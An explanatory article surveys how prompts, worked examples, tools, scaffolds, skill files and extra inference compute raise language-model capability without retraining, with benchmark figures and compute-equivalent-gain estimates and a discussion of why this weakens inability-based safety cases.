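# How much prompts, tools, scaffolds and instructions raise AI capability without retraining

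## Ways to raise a model's performance without retraining it

A large language model responds to text according to its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers usually leave the weights alone after training, but people can still improve the model's performance with add-ons, which are methods that don't change the weights. For example, they can word a request better, show the model a few solved problems, connect it to a search engine, let it attempt a task many times, or write a program that organises its work. Add-ons matter in AI safety because developers often justify a release by showing that the model fails at dangerous tasks, and a model that fails when tested may succeed later with better add-ons.

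The program that connects a model to a task can greatly affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives the OpenAI model's scores under two programs that relay the games to it. The "Standard" program passes the model a text record of the game and any notes the model wrote in its earlier replies. The "Provider Adapter" program also passes back the model's private reasoning from earlier turns, and it summarises old turns when the conversation grows long. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with Standard and 98.6% with Provider Adapter. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The maximum-setting run cost about $26,000 with Standard and $17,000 with Provider Adapter.

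Astra's weights were the same in all of these runs. The two programs differed in what they gave the model to read at each turn. Other add-ons change what the model can do or the order in which it does them, and many change all three.

### The kinds of add-on

The easiest add-on is a better prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the model. For example, asking the model to work through a problem step by step leads it to write out intermediate results before answering. A prompt can also include worked examples, which are a few problems of the same type with their solutions. The model picks up the format and often the method from them, but this lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

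Tools extend what a model can do. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. An outside program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. For example, a model with a code interpreter can do long arithmetic by running code instead of working through it in prose.

Developers can also improve results by using more computation on each task. They can have the model produce a hundred answers and keep the most common one, or the one that passes a test. Or they can raise the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one task, so that the model has room to reason longer and recover from mistakes.

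A scaffold, often called a harness, is the program around a model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and determines what happens next. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) lists perception, memory, tool use, error recovery and the allocation of computation among its jobs. An agent is a model that a scaffold runs in a loop, so that it can take many steps without a person intervening between them.

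Memory is the clearest example of how much a scaffold can affect performance. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested a low-cost OpenAI model on short episodes in which it was shown a fact early on and needed it much later to pick one of ten options. With the whole history in view, the model was right 200 times out of 200. When the scaffold dropped the oldest turns and the model couldn't retrieve the fact, it was right 15 times out of 200, about what guessing would give. When the same scaffold let the model look the fact up, the score returned to 200 out of 200, though this used some extra text.

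Changing the scaffold can affect a model's score a good deal, but not every change is an improvement, and a scaffold that works well for one model may be mediocre for another. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) puts the typical spread between scaffolds running the same model at 15.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points between repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three scaffolds across seven models, rerunning every model to measure how much scores vary from run to run, and finds that no scaffold consistently leads on its hard tasks.

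The newest kind of add-on is the skill file, a reusable package of written procedures that an agent loads when a task needs it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as a document of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material. A skill file has no effect without a scaffold that finds it and puts its contents in the model's context.

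### One game, with and without equipment

The ARC-AGI-3 game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A model cannot play it on its own because it only takes in and produces text. If given the first screen as a grid of characters, it could describe the maze and suggest a move, but something else has to send that move to the game and fetch the next screen.

ARC Prize's Standard program is a minimal scaffold. On each turn, the model reads the visible history, reasons about the position, and replies with a move and any notes it wants to keep. It has to work out routes and predict patrols by reasoning in text. The model loses that reasoning when the turn ends, and it loses the oldest turns once the history exceeds its limit.

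ARC Prize also ran Astra inside PRO-LONG, a scaffold that gives the model a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run code. The model first wrote a route-finder, `maze_solver.py`, then a program for the rules of combat and another for the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared the predicted state of the game with what the screen showed. The model could then run a search to find a way past a patrol, whereas with fewer tools it must reason through the possibilities one by one. ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

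### Why fine-tuning is a separate matter

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data. It differs from add-ons because it changes the model's weights, though it also happens after the main training run and is often cheap. It requires either a copy of the weights or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service, whereas anyone with an account can write a better prompt or build a scaffold.

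The best-known estimate combines gains from methods that change a model's weights with gains from methods that don't. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys five types of "post-training enhancements", a class that includes fine-tuning. Of the sixteen techniques in its summary table, eleven involve fine-tuning, including some that look like pure add-ons. Toolformer, for example, was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, so its gain reflects new weights as well as new tools.

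Davidson and colleagues concluded that most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a similar figure. It lists prompts, tools, choosing among several answers, scaffolds and groups of cooperating models, none of which changes the model's weights, and puts the benefit of such techniques at five to twenty times the training compute. That range probably comes from Davidson and colleagues, but their figures were lower bounds, and the enhancements they surveyed included some that do change the weights. Including those did not necessarily inflate the figures, since some of the pure prompting techniques in the 2023 table also score above five. But the overall figures do not show what a person without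 access to the weights could achieve.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use "systems gain" for the benefit of scaffolds and tools, but they also include the benefit of fine-tuning for a narrow purpose.

### Ability revealed and ability supplied

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. The term implies that the model already has the ability, which is sometimes true. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. The company's GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on the benchmark, so OpenAI staff reviewed its attempts to find out why. They found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages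 once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in attributing a low score to the scaffold, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show the same pattern. Neither setting contains any information about the games, so whatever Sol used to solve those levels was either in its weights or in what it had observed while playing. The earlier scaffold had kept the model from using it.

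Other add-ons supply something that the model lacked. In one intrusion-detection task that Li and colleagues tested, expert-written skill files raised agents' pass rate from zero to 81.5%. Goemans and colleagues use the term "asset gain" for a more worrying version, in which a government might combine a model with classified data, such as a list of undisclosed software vulnerabilities. Better prompting would not have shown the developer what the model could do with that list, because the model did not contain it.

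The distinction between the two is not sharp. In tu93, Astra wrote its own solvers, so the programming skill was in the weights, but it ran them on a computer that someone else supplied. Similarly, a skill file helps only if the model can follow it.

Add-ons that reveal an ability the model already had and add-ons that supply a new one both matter to someone judging what a deployed system can do. An attacker who encrypts a hospital's records does the same harm whether the crucial step came from the model or from a skill file. The distinction helps explain how a safety test goes wrong. If an add-on reveals an ability, the test underestimated the model. If the add-on supplies one, the test may have been accurate about the model but misleading about the system people later built from it. The distinction also affects who can close the gap between the tested model and the more capable system.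 Anyone who hears about a better way of handling memory can use it, while a classified database is available only to those who hold it.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's tested performance and the performance it could reach with better add-ons. Nobody can measure it directly at the time of the test, because that would require already having the better add-ons.

### Inability claims

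An inability claim is the claim that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks a dangerous capability. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) phrase it as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". The argument is attractive because it does not depend on the model refusing bad requests, or on filters that an attacker might get around. To support it, a developer first works out how the model could contribute to harm, such as by helping an unskilled person break into critical infrastructure. The developer then picks test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as finding and exploiting planted software flaws, and shows that the model scores too low to raise that person to the level of a more skilled attacker.

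In 2024, developers relied mainly on such arguments to claim that current systems could not cause catastrophic harm, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). These arguments have since become harder to support with tests. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report addressed the danger of its models automating AI research. The models had maxed out most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic based its judgement of their capability mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an independent evaluation group. Those staff presumably had access to the company's own scaffolds and tools, an advantage over testing the models alone, but their answers could reflect only the add-ons that existed at the time.

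*Safety Cases* (2024), an early and influential statement of the argument, lists as one premise that the system will keep failing the test tasks even as it learns or people modify it during deployment. Add-ons can make this premise false. The test happens once, but afterwards users keep finding better prompts and building agents, and the developer keeps improving the product around the model. Goemans and colleagues warn that a technically skilled attacker could do more by building an agent than by typing questions into a chat window. Anyone who steals the weights can do all of this out of the developer's sight. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat a measured capability as a lower bound.

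A developer can try to anticipate this by testing the model with the best add-ons available. That narrows the elicitation gap, but one team still has to match what everyone else might come up with. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research doubts that a developer could ever assemble a test team comparable to the entire machine-learning research community. Attackers also don't each need to invent their own scaffold, because, as Goemans and colleagues observe, the method for building one spreads freely once somebody has published it.

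Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the impressive demonstrations of scaffolds used models at or near the frontier, which supports the objection that the weights still set the limit. They reply that add-ons let more people do harm even if they never raise that limit. The evidence on whether the model or its add-ons matter more is mixed. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra with the poor scaffold (62.7%) beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol with the good one (38.3%), though on a different set of games. On SWE-bench, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that new models with a minimal scaffold had historically not even matched the previous generation's best agent, although the gap had recently been shrinking. Even if the weights matter more, a claim that a model is incapable of something fails if add-ons carry that model across the relevant threshold.

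The risk of relying on a safety claim depends on what the developer can still do after release. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the tests as add-ons improve, and restrict or withdraw the model if the results change. If the weights are openly released, later tests may still reveal a danger, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. The safety margin, which is the distance between tested capability and the danger threshold, therefore has to be wide enough on the day of release to allow for later add-ons.

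## Measuring a gain, and the compute-equivalent gain

To set a safety margin, a developer has to know roughly how far an add-on can raise a score. The basic method is a paired comparison, in which a tester runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the add-on and subtracts one score from the other. An unusually hard task lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out. Li and colleagues tested skill files this way, making three attempts at each task in each condition and starting each attempt in a fresh copy of the computing environment. The repeats matter because a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

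If the two sides differ in anything besides the add-on, the subtraction measures that as well.

### Unequal budgets, leaked answers and selected tasks

Many add-ons lead a model to read and write more text, which can raise its score by itself. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, kept the scaffold fixed and let six models work past each benchmark's usual token budget. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark whose usual budget was already large. An add-on that only increased token use could therefore appear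 to add about 12 points on the first two benchmarks and almost nothing on the third.

It is hard to tell afterwards whether a gain came from a scaffold's design or from extra spending. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, including one that has OpenAI's Codex agent stop and report a difficulty before it continues. The higher a scaffold scored, the more it cost to run. The extra spending may have produced the gains, but an agent that reaches a further level also keeps playing, so some of the spending may be a result of doing well.

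A tester can deal with this by holding spending equal and comparing scores, or by holding the score equal and comparing spending. In a July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR notes that comparing scores at one level of spending works well only if they have levelled off by then. If scores are still rising, the result depends on the budget the tester chose. Comparing spending at one score avoids that problem but gives a finite answer only if both versions can reach the score. The two methods can also give very different impressions of the same add-on. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran the same model in three scaffolds and found pass rates within 8 points of each other, but up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task.

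An add-on can also contain the answers. A skill file that includes a test task's expected output will raise the score without making the model better at that type of work. Li and colleagues screened for this automatically, rejecting skill files that contained task-specific file names, unexplained constants or commands copied from the reference solution. Feedback from the tester can leak information too. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger budget added 15.5 points when the scaffold reported to the model whether each submitted answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it did not. Both sides of a comparison need the same feedback, but the higher figure is not necessarily the wrong one to use, because someone attacking a real computer system often finds out whether an attempt worked.

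The choice of tasks can exaggerate a gain even if every run is fair. Li and colleagues' reviewers rejected tasks on which the conditions showed no measurable difference, because such tasks do little to distinguish good skill files from bad ones. The average gain of 16.6 points therefore probably overstates the gain from skill files on a random sample of similar work. Davidson and colleagues suspect a similar bias in the research literature, since people who invent a technique tend to publish results from the benchmarks on which it does well.

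### Training compute as a common unit

Even fairly measured gains are hard to compare across benchmarks. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general-knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress, and some benchmarks don't use percentages. Davidson and colleagues proposed converting every gain into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They chose it because models trained with more compute reliably do better on a wide range of tasks.

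The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, takes four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model would need to score *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide the two: CEG = *C′* / *C*.

The models should also be compute-optimal, meaning that the developer split the compute between model size and training data in the way that gives the best performance. Otherwise *C* is more compute than was needed to reach the model's score, and the ratio is inaccurate.

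Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, is a useful example. Google trained PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens each. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model took 540/62, or about 9, times as much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 62-billion model with chain-of-thought prompting beat the 540-billion model without it. PaLM without this prompting would therefore have needed more than 9 times the compute to match the prompted model, so the CEG is more than 9.

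This comparison can't show how much more, because the prompted model scored above the largest plain PaLM and there was no bigger one to compare it with. The true figure could be 10 or 1,000. Most of the 2023 estimates are lower bounds for this reason, and the bounds often depend on which model sizes companies happened to build. For example, the figure of 26 appears for both few-shot prompting (giving the model several worked examples) and a technique in which a second model checks answers. In both cases, it is the ratio of the largest GPT-3's size to that of a much smaller version.

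Getting an estimate instead of a bound requires fitting a curve to the plain models' scores and extending it, which can produce large errors. Davidson and colleagues did this for LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions, on a question-answering benchmark. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took perhaps 10 times the compute and added 15 points, while LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent, so they estimated the CEG at 10^(39/15), or about 400. They had only two data points for the curve and call the result very uncertain.

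The CEG of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting may be too high, even as a lower bound. Google had trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on too little data for its size, and a better-trained model with the same compute would have been harder to beat. Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from newer models, which probably had less of this problem. The CEG fell between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model did worse than the smaller one without the prompt, so the calculation was meaningless. Some of the drop from 9 is due to the new tasks, most of which involved less mathematics. Still, the original figure looks much too high as a general estimate for that prompt.

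### The 2023 estimates, with and without fine-tuning

The table below separates techniques that leave the model's weights unchanged from those that involve fine-tuning. It lists the compute needed for inference, which means running a model after training, as a multiple of the compute needed without the enhancement.

| Technique | CEG | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights unchanged** | | |
| Few-shot prompting | > 26 on SuperGLUE (language understanding); about 2 on two other benchmarks | 5 to 50 |
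| Chain of thought | > 9 on several benchmarks; 1.2 to 2 in the second estimate | 10 |
| LATS agent | > 10 on HumanEval (programming) | about 80 |
| Tree of thoughts (searching over lines of reasoning) | Not enough data | 100 |
| Parsel (splitting a program into parts) | Not enough data | Not estimated |
| **Fine-tuning involved** | | |
| Toolformer | > 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 1 |
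| WebGPT (web browsing) | > 13 on answering questions | 1 |
| Memory retrieval | > 43 on one dataset; lower on others | < 1.1 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | > 26 on mathematics | 200 |
| Verifier trained on individual steps | about 8 over an ordinary verifier | 1 |
| AlphaCode sample selection | about 6 on programming | < 2 |
| Cleaner science and mathematics data | about 5 on science; > 67 on mathematics | 1 |
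| Cleaner data plus majority voting | > 6 on science; > 2,000 on mathematics | > 16 to > 64 |
| Learning from a larger model | about 10 | 1 |
| Training on self-written puzzles | > 22 on programming | 1 |
| InstructGPT | > 3,900 on following instructions; none on many benchmarks | 1 |

Only three of the five techniques that leave the weights unchanged have a CEG. All three exceed 5, consistent with the headline finding that most enhancements are worth more than a fivefold increase in compute. But chain of thought drops below 5 in the second estimate, and few-shot prompting is worth only about 2 on some benchmarks. The figure for LATS depends on outside guesses at how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The evidence that add-ons alone are worth 5 to 20 times the training compute is therefore much weaker than the length of the table suggests.

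The two groups also differ in who pays for the extra compute, and when. Most of the fine-tuned techniques need extra compute only once, typically under 1% of the original training compute, and the model then uses about as much compute per run as before. The three techniques that have a CEG and leave the weights unchanged multiply the compute needed for every use by 5 to about 80. This hardly matters to someone who wants to carry out one dangerous task, because a single use of a model is cheap, but it matters much more to a company answering millions of requests.

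For a few fine-tuned systems, the gain from methods that don't change the weights can be estimated separately. AlphaCode generates many candidate programs and submits a few of them. With its other enhancements in place, a model with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand samples. Sampling a thousand times as much was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 100-fold. The gain from majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer, can also be separated from the gain from cleaner data. Based on fitted curves, voting multiplied the CEG by only 1.2 on GSM8K and 2.4 on a set of science questions. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the factor was about 700, but this is the ratio of a CEG of 1.2 million to one of 1,700, and Davidson and colleagues describe some of these fitted values as implausibly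 high.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They apply to GPT-3, PaLM and other models from 2023 or earlier, and many current models reason step by step without being prompted to.

### An estimate for reasoning models

Later researchers have used the CEG mostly to compare training methods. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI published the estimate closest to one for add-ons, in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It concerns models trained to reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of earlier GPT models. It used the curve to estimate how much compute a model of that kind would need to match o1, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, which it assumed was o1's starting point. The result was about 9 on a benchmark of PhD-level science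 questions. Similar calculations for other OpenAI and Anthropic models gave values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

That figure combines reasoning training, which changes the weights, with longer thinking, which does not. Epoch AI could separate the two using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users could turn its "extended thinking" on or off without changing the weights. It found that they contributed about equally. CEGs multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about threefold for each. The threefold gain from longer thinking required 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, and Anthropic had already trained the model to use them well. The calculation also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

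Gundlach, Brown and colleagues have since studied scaffolds on a public leaderboard of agents. They cite the 2023 CEG figure of about 10 for LATS, but report their own results as changes in log-odds and in cost, and don't estimate a new CEG.

### Where training compute fails as a yardstick

The CEG is useful mainly because it lets us compare an add-on with a larger model. The comparison is misleading if the add-on helps with only one type of task. A calculator improves arithmetic, while five times the training compute usually improves performance a little on everything. Toolformer's gains were uneven, for example. It had a translation system among its tools but did not become noticeably better at translation.

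A high CEG may also mean that extra training compute barely improves performance on the task. In the InstructGPT experiments, a well-written prompt raised human raters' preference for GPT-3's answers more than a 130-fold increase in model size did. Without the prompt, larger models may have pleased the raters only slightly more than small ones. If performance barely rises with model size, even a modest improvement is equivalent to an enormous amount of compute.

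On some tasks the curve may never reach the enhanced score. Davidson and colleagues declined to calculate a CEG for agents that browse the web or control laboratory equipment, because no plain language model of any size can do those things. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, 2026) proves that a scaffold that calls a model many times and stores intermediate results between calls can solve problems that a single pass through a network of fixed depth cannot, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. This holds even if each call only looks something up. Gai also trained models on records of the scaffold at work, and they did not match it. For such problems the CEG of the scaffold may be infinite. However, the proof covers problems of unlimited size, so a large enough model might still match the scaffold on a benchmark whose questions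 are all short. A model that writes out its reasoning also makes many passes, which narrows the gap between it and a scaffold.

The value of an add-on can also change with the size of the model. Chain-of-thought prompting generally helped larger models more, so a CEG measured on a small model may not apply to a frontier one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares training methods, therefore treats the CEG as a function of compute instead of a single number. It found that a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older type of network at one scale and a 26-fold advantage at a scale 30 times larger, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

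When the gain depends on scale, the definition of the CEG is ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues define it as how many times more compute the plain model would need to match the enhanced one, but it could also be defined as how many times less compute the enhanced model would need to match the plain one. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a plain model's score and 12 to an enhanced model's, and both score zero at one unit of compute. At 100,000 units they score 50 and 60. The first definition gives a CEG of 10, because the plain model would need 10 times the compute to reach 60. The second gives about 7, because the enhanced model could reach 50 with about a seventh of its compute.

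Training compute has also recently become a weaker guide to ability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at coding, search and other useful tasks. OpenAI had focused more on reasoning training, which could then improve models with far less compute than a larger initial training run. It is also unclear which compute to count. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, part of the large model's compute arguably belongs in the small one's total.

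Compute still matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined the best scores that developers had achieved with a given amount of compute after all further training. Those scores rose steadily with compute, whereas the scores of models straight out of initial training often dipped as compute increased. But two models with the same compute can now score very differently, so a CEG has to specify which kind of training the plain model received. An add-on could be equivalent to ten times the compute when measured against 2023 models, and much less when measured against reasoning models.

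### Percentage points, normalised gain and log-odds

Most studies of add-ons report a simpler measure than the CEG, and here too the choice of unit can determine which gain looks larger. Two results from Li and colleagues' skill-file tests show this. Both used the OpenHands scaffold, one with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other with the weaker MiniMax M2.7.

| | GPT-5.5 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without skill files | 51.5% | 18.1% |
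| Pass rate with skill files | 67.3% | 34.9% |
| Gain in percentage points | 15.8 | 16.8 |
| Normalised gain | 32.6% | 20.5% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.66 | 0.89 |

In percentage points, the two are practically tied. MiniMax is ahead by one point, which is well within the noise for 87 tasks with three attempts each.

Normalised gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the add-on closes. GPT-5.5 had 48.5 points left to gain and gained 15.8 of them, or 32.6%. MiniMax had 81.9 points left, so its slightly larger gain was a much smaller share. Skill files therefore removed about a third of GPT-5.5's failures and a fifth of MiniMax's. The measure is useful to someone who depends on a system and has to deal with each failure. METR suggests a related scale for reliability, the number of nines in the success rate, on which going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from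 99% to 99.9%. That scale ranks these two gains the same way because it also depends only on the proportion of failures removed.

The log-odds of a pass rate *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The gain is the difference between the log-odds with and without the add-on. Skill files raised GPT-5.5's log-odds by 0.66 and MiniMax's by 0.89, which means they multiplied the odds of success by 1.9 and 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues use this scale because a point gained near the top of a benchmark often represents more progress than a point gained in the middle. The same is true near the bottom, where MiniMax started.

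Another argument for log-odds is that a gain measured in them can be converted directly into a CEG if two assumptions hold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If that is right, equal steps in capability produce equal steps in log-odds on any one benchmark. The second assumption is that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. If, for illustration, ten times the training compute added exactly 1 to the log-odds on this benchmark, skill files would have a CEG of about 4.6 for GPT-5.5 and 7.7 for MiniMax.

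But this ranking depends on the exact shape of the curve. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive a slightly different curve by assuming that a model answers a question correctly only if it gets every token right, and that its error on each token shrinks as a power of training compute. On their curve, −ln(−ln *p*) rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. By that measure GPT-5.5 gained 0.52 and MiniMax 0.48, so the order reverses. Both curves are S-shaped and fit benchmark data reasonably well, so we can't tell from these two results which model gained more in terms of compute.

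The best unit therefore depends on the decision. Fogelson and colleagues make this point about AI metrics generally, noting that someone who needs a nearly perfect score on a fixed set of tasks will value progress differently from someone who wants ever fewer errors. Tests of dangerous capabilities often start from very low scores, where normalised gain can be misleading. An add-on that raises a pass rate from 1% to 2% has a normalised gain of only 1%, but it adds 0.70 to the log-odds, more than skill files added for GPT-5.5. If an attacker can try repeatedly and tell when an attempt has worked, that add-on cuts the expected number of attempts needed to succeed from 100 to 50.

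Log-odds cannot usefully measure a gain when the model never succeeds without the add-on. Expert skill files raised the pass rate on the intrusion-detection task from zero to 81.5%, which is an infinite gain in log-odds, but so is going from no successes to one. In such cases it is better to report the two pass rates and the number of attempts.

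## Prompt wording and worked examples

A prompt can change a model's output without changing its weights because the model uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. Each token the model writes is added to that text, so if a prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning, that reasoning affects everything the model writes afterward.

One explanation is that the model uses the prompt to infer which of many possible tasks it faces. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) uses this idea to calculate how many solved examples a written description is worth. A step-by-step workflow specifies much more of a task than an instruction to write a report as an accountant. The calculations are for a toy problem, predicting a number from five inputs that each have an unknown coefficient. A description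 that gives every coefficient to within about 0.1 is worth about 106 examples to an ideal predictor that has seen none. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to some other task, it is worth fewer than 5, however precise it is. After 100 examples, the predictor has good evidence of whether the description fits, and the same doubtful description is worth about 84 more. Real language models made much less use of very precise descriptions than the ideal predictor when they answered immediately, but most came close to it when they could reason first.

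### Solved examples

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that few-shot prompting excited researchers because it let a model generalise from a few solved examples without further training. The early gains were large on some benchmarks and small on others.

On mathematics problems, human-written examples can now lower the scores of models that already write out their reasoning. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on the 1,300 test problems of GSM8K. They used one to 16 randomly chosen examples and averaged ten runs. The table gives the best result for each type of example, which if anything overstates how well the examples work.

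| Model | Question only | Human-written examples | Model's own solutions as examples | "Let's think step by step", no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B (trained for mathematics) | 83.8% | 74.2% | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 87.6% | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 80.3% | 84.4% | 81.4% |

Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. They helped only Llama, which sometimes answered before reasoning. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that such examples distract a model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style and format, and the results from using the models' own solutions as examples fit that explanation. The scoring method can also account for part of the drop. With one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer.

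Developers often report scores from prompts that include human-written examples. Mathstral's official GSM8K score was 77.1%, nearly 7 points lower than its score with no examples. A safety test that used prompts like these could underestimate a model's capability.

Even well-chosen examples can lower a reasoning model's accuracy. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters, giving them detailed solutions to problems similar to each question. The solutions were written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

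Wang and colleagues found two causes. Sometimes the models copied steps from an example that only looked similar. One model, asked about arranging the digits 1 to 8, reused a trick from a different problem about the same digits. In other cases the models failed to adapt a useful strategy from the example. The researchers therefore had the model compare the example with the new problem, write down what might carry over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example. This raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, from 34% to 48%. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points, which is less than one problem's worth.

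Correct examples can lower a model's accuracy, even on simple tasks. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 labelled sentences and asked them to classify another as positive or negative. Replacing some examples with negated sentences such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled negative, lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences, in some cases below the level with no examples.

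Examples still help when the task is new to the model and it has little room to reason. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested recent commercial models on an invented pattern task in which fruit names stood for points in a hidden network. With reasoning off or low and replies limited to 16 tokens, the models improved substantially with more examples, and GPT-6.1 Terra passed 80% with 32 examples. No familiar phrase could have described that pattern to the model, whereas a trained model can work out what to do from a school mathematics problem alone.

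### Instructions to reason step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) traces it to two papers, one that included worked reasoning in the prompt's examples and another that got similar behaviour from a short phrase with no examples.

*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) tracked the gain over time by testing leading models from three dates on up to 300 true-or-false logic questions, where guessing would score 50%. The last column of the table shows the effect of a written procedure for "bottom-up" reasoning, which starts from the known facts and applies the rules until it reaches the answer.

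| Model | Question only | Step-by-step instruction | One worked example | Bottom-up procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2023) | 47% | 65% | 66% | 69% |
| Gemini (2023) | 48% | 40.7% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 75% | 94% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3% | 86.3% | 92% | 98.3% |
| Claude (2024) | 83% | 83.7% | 85% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 93% | 93% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 94.3% | 95.7% | 91.7% | 97% |
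| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 100% |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 90.7% | 100% | 100% |

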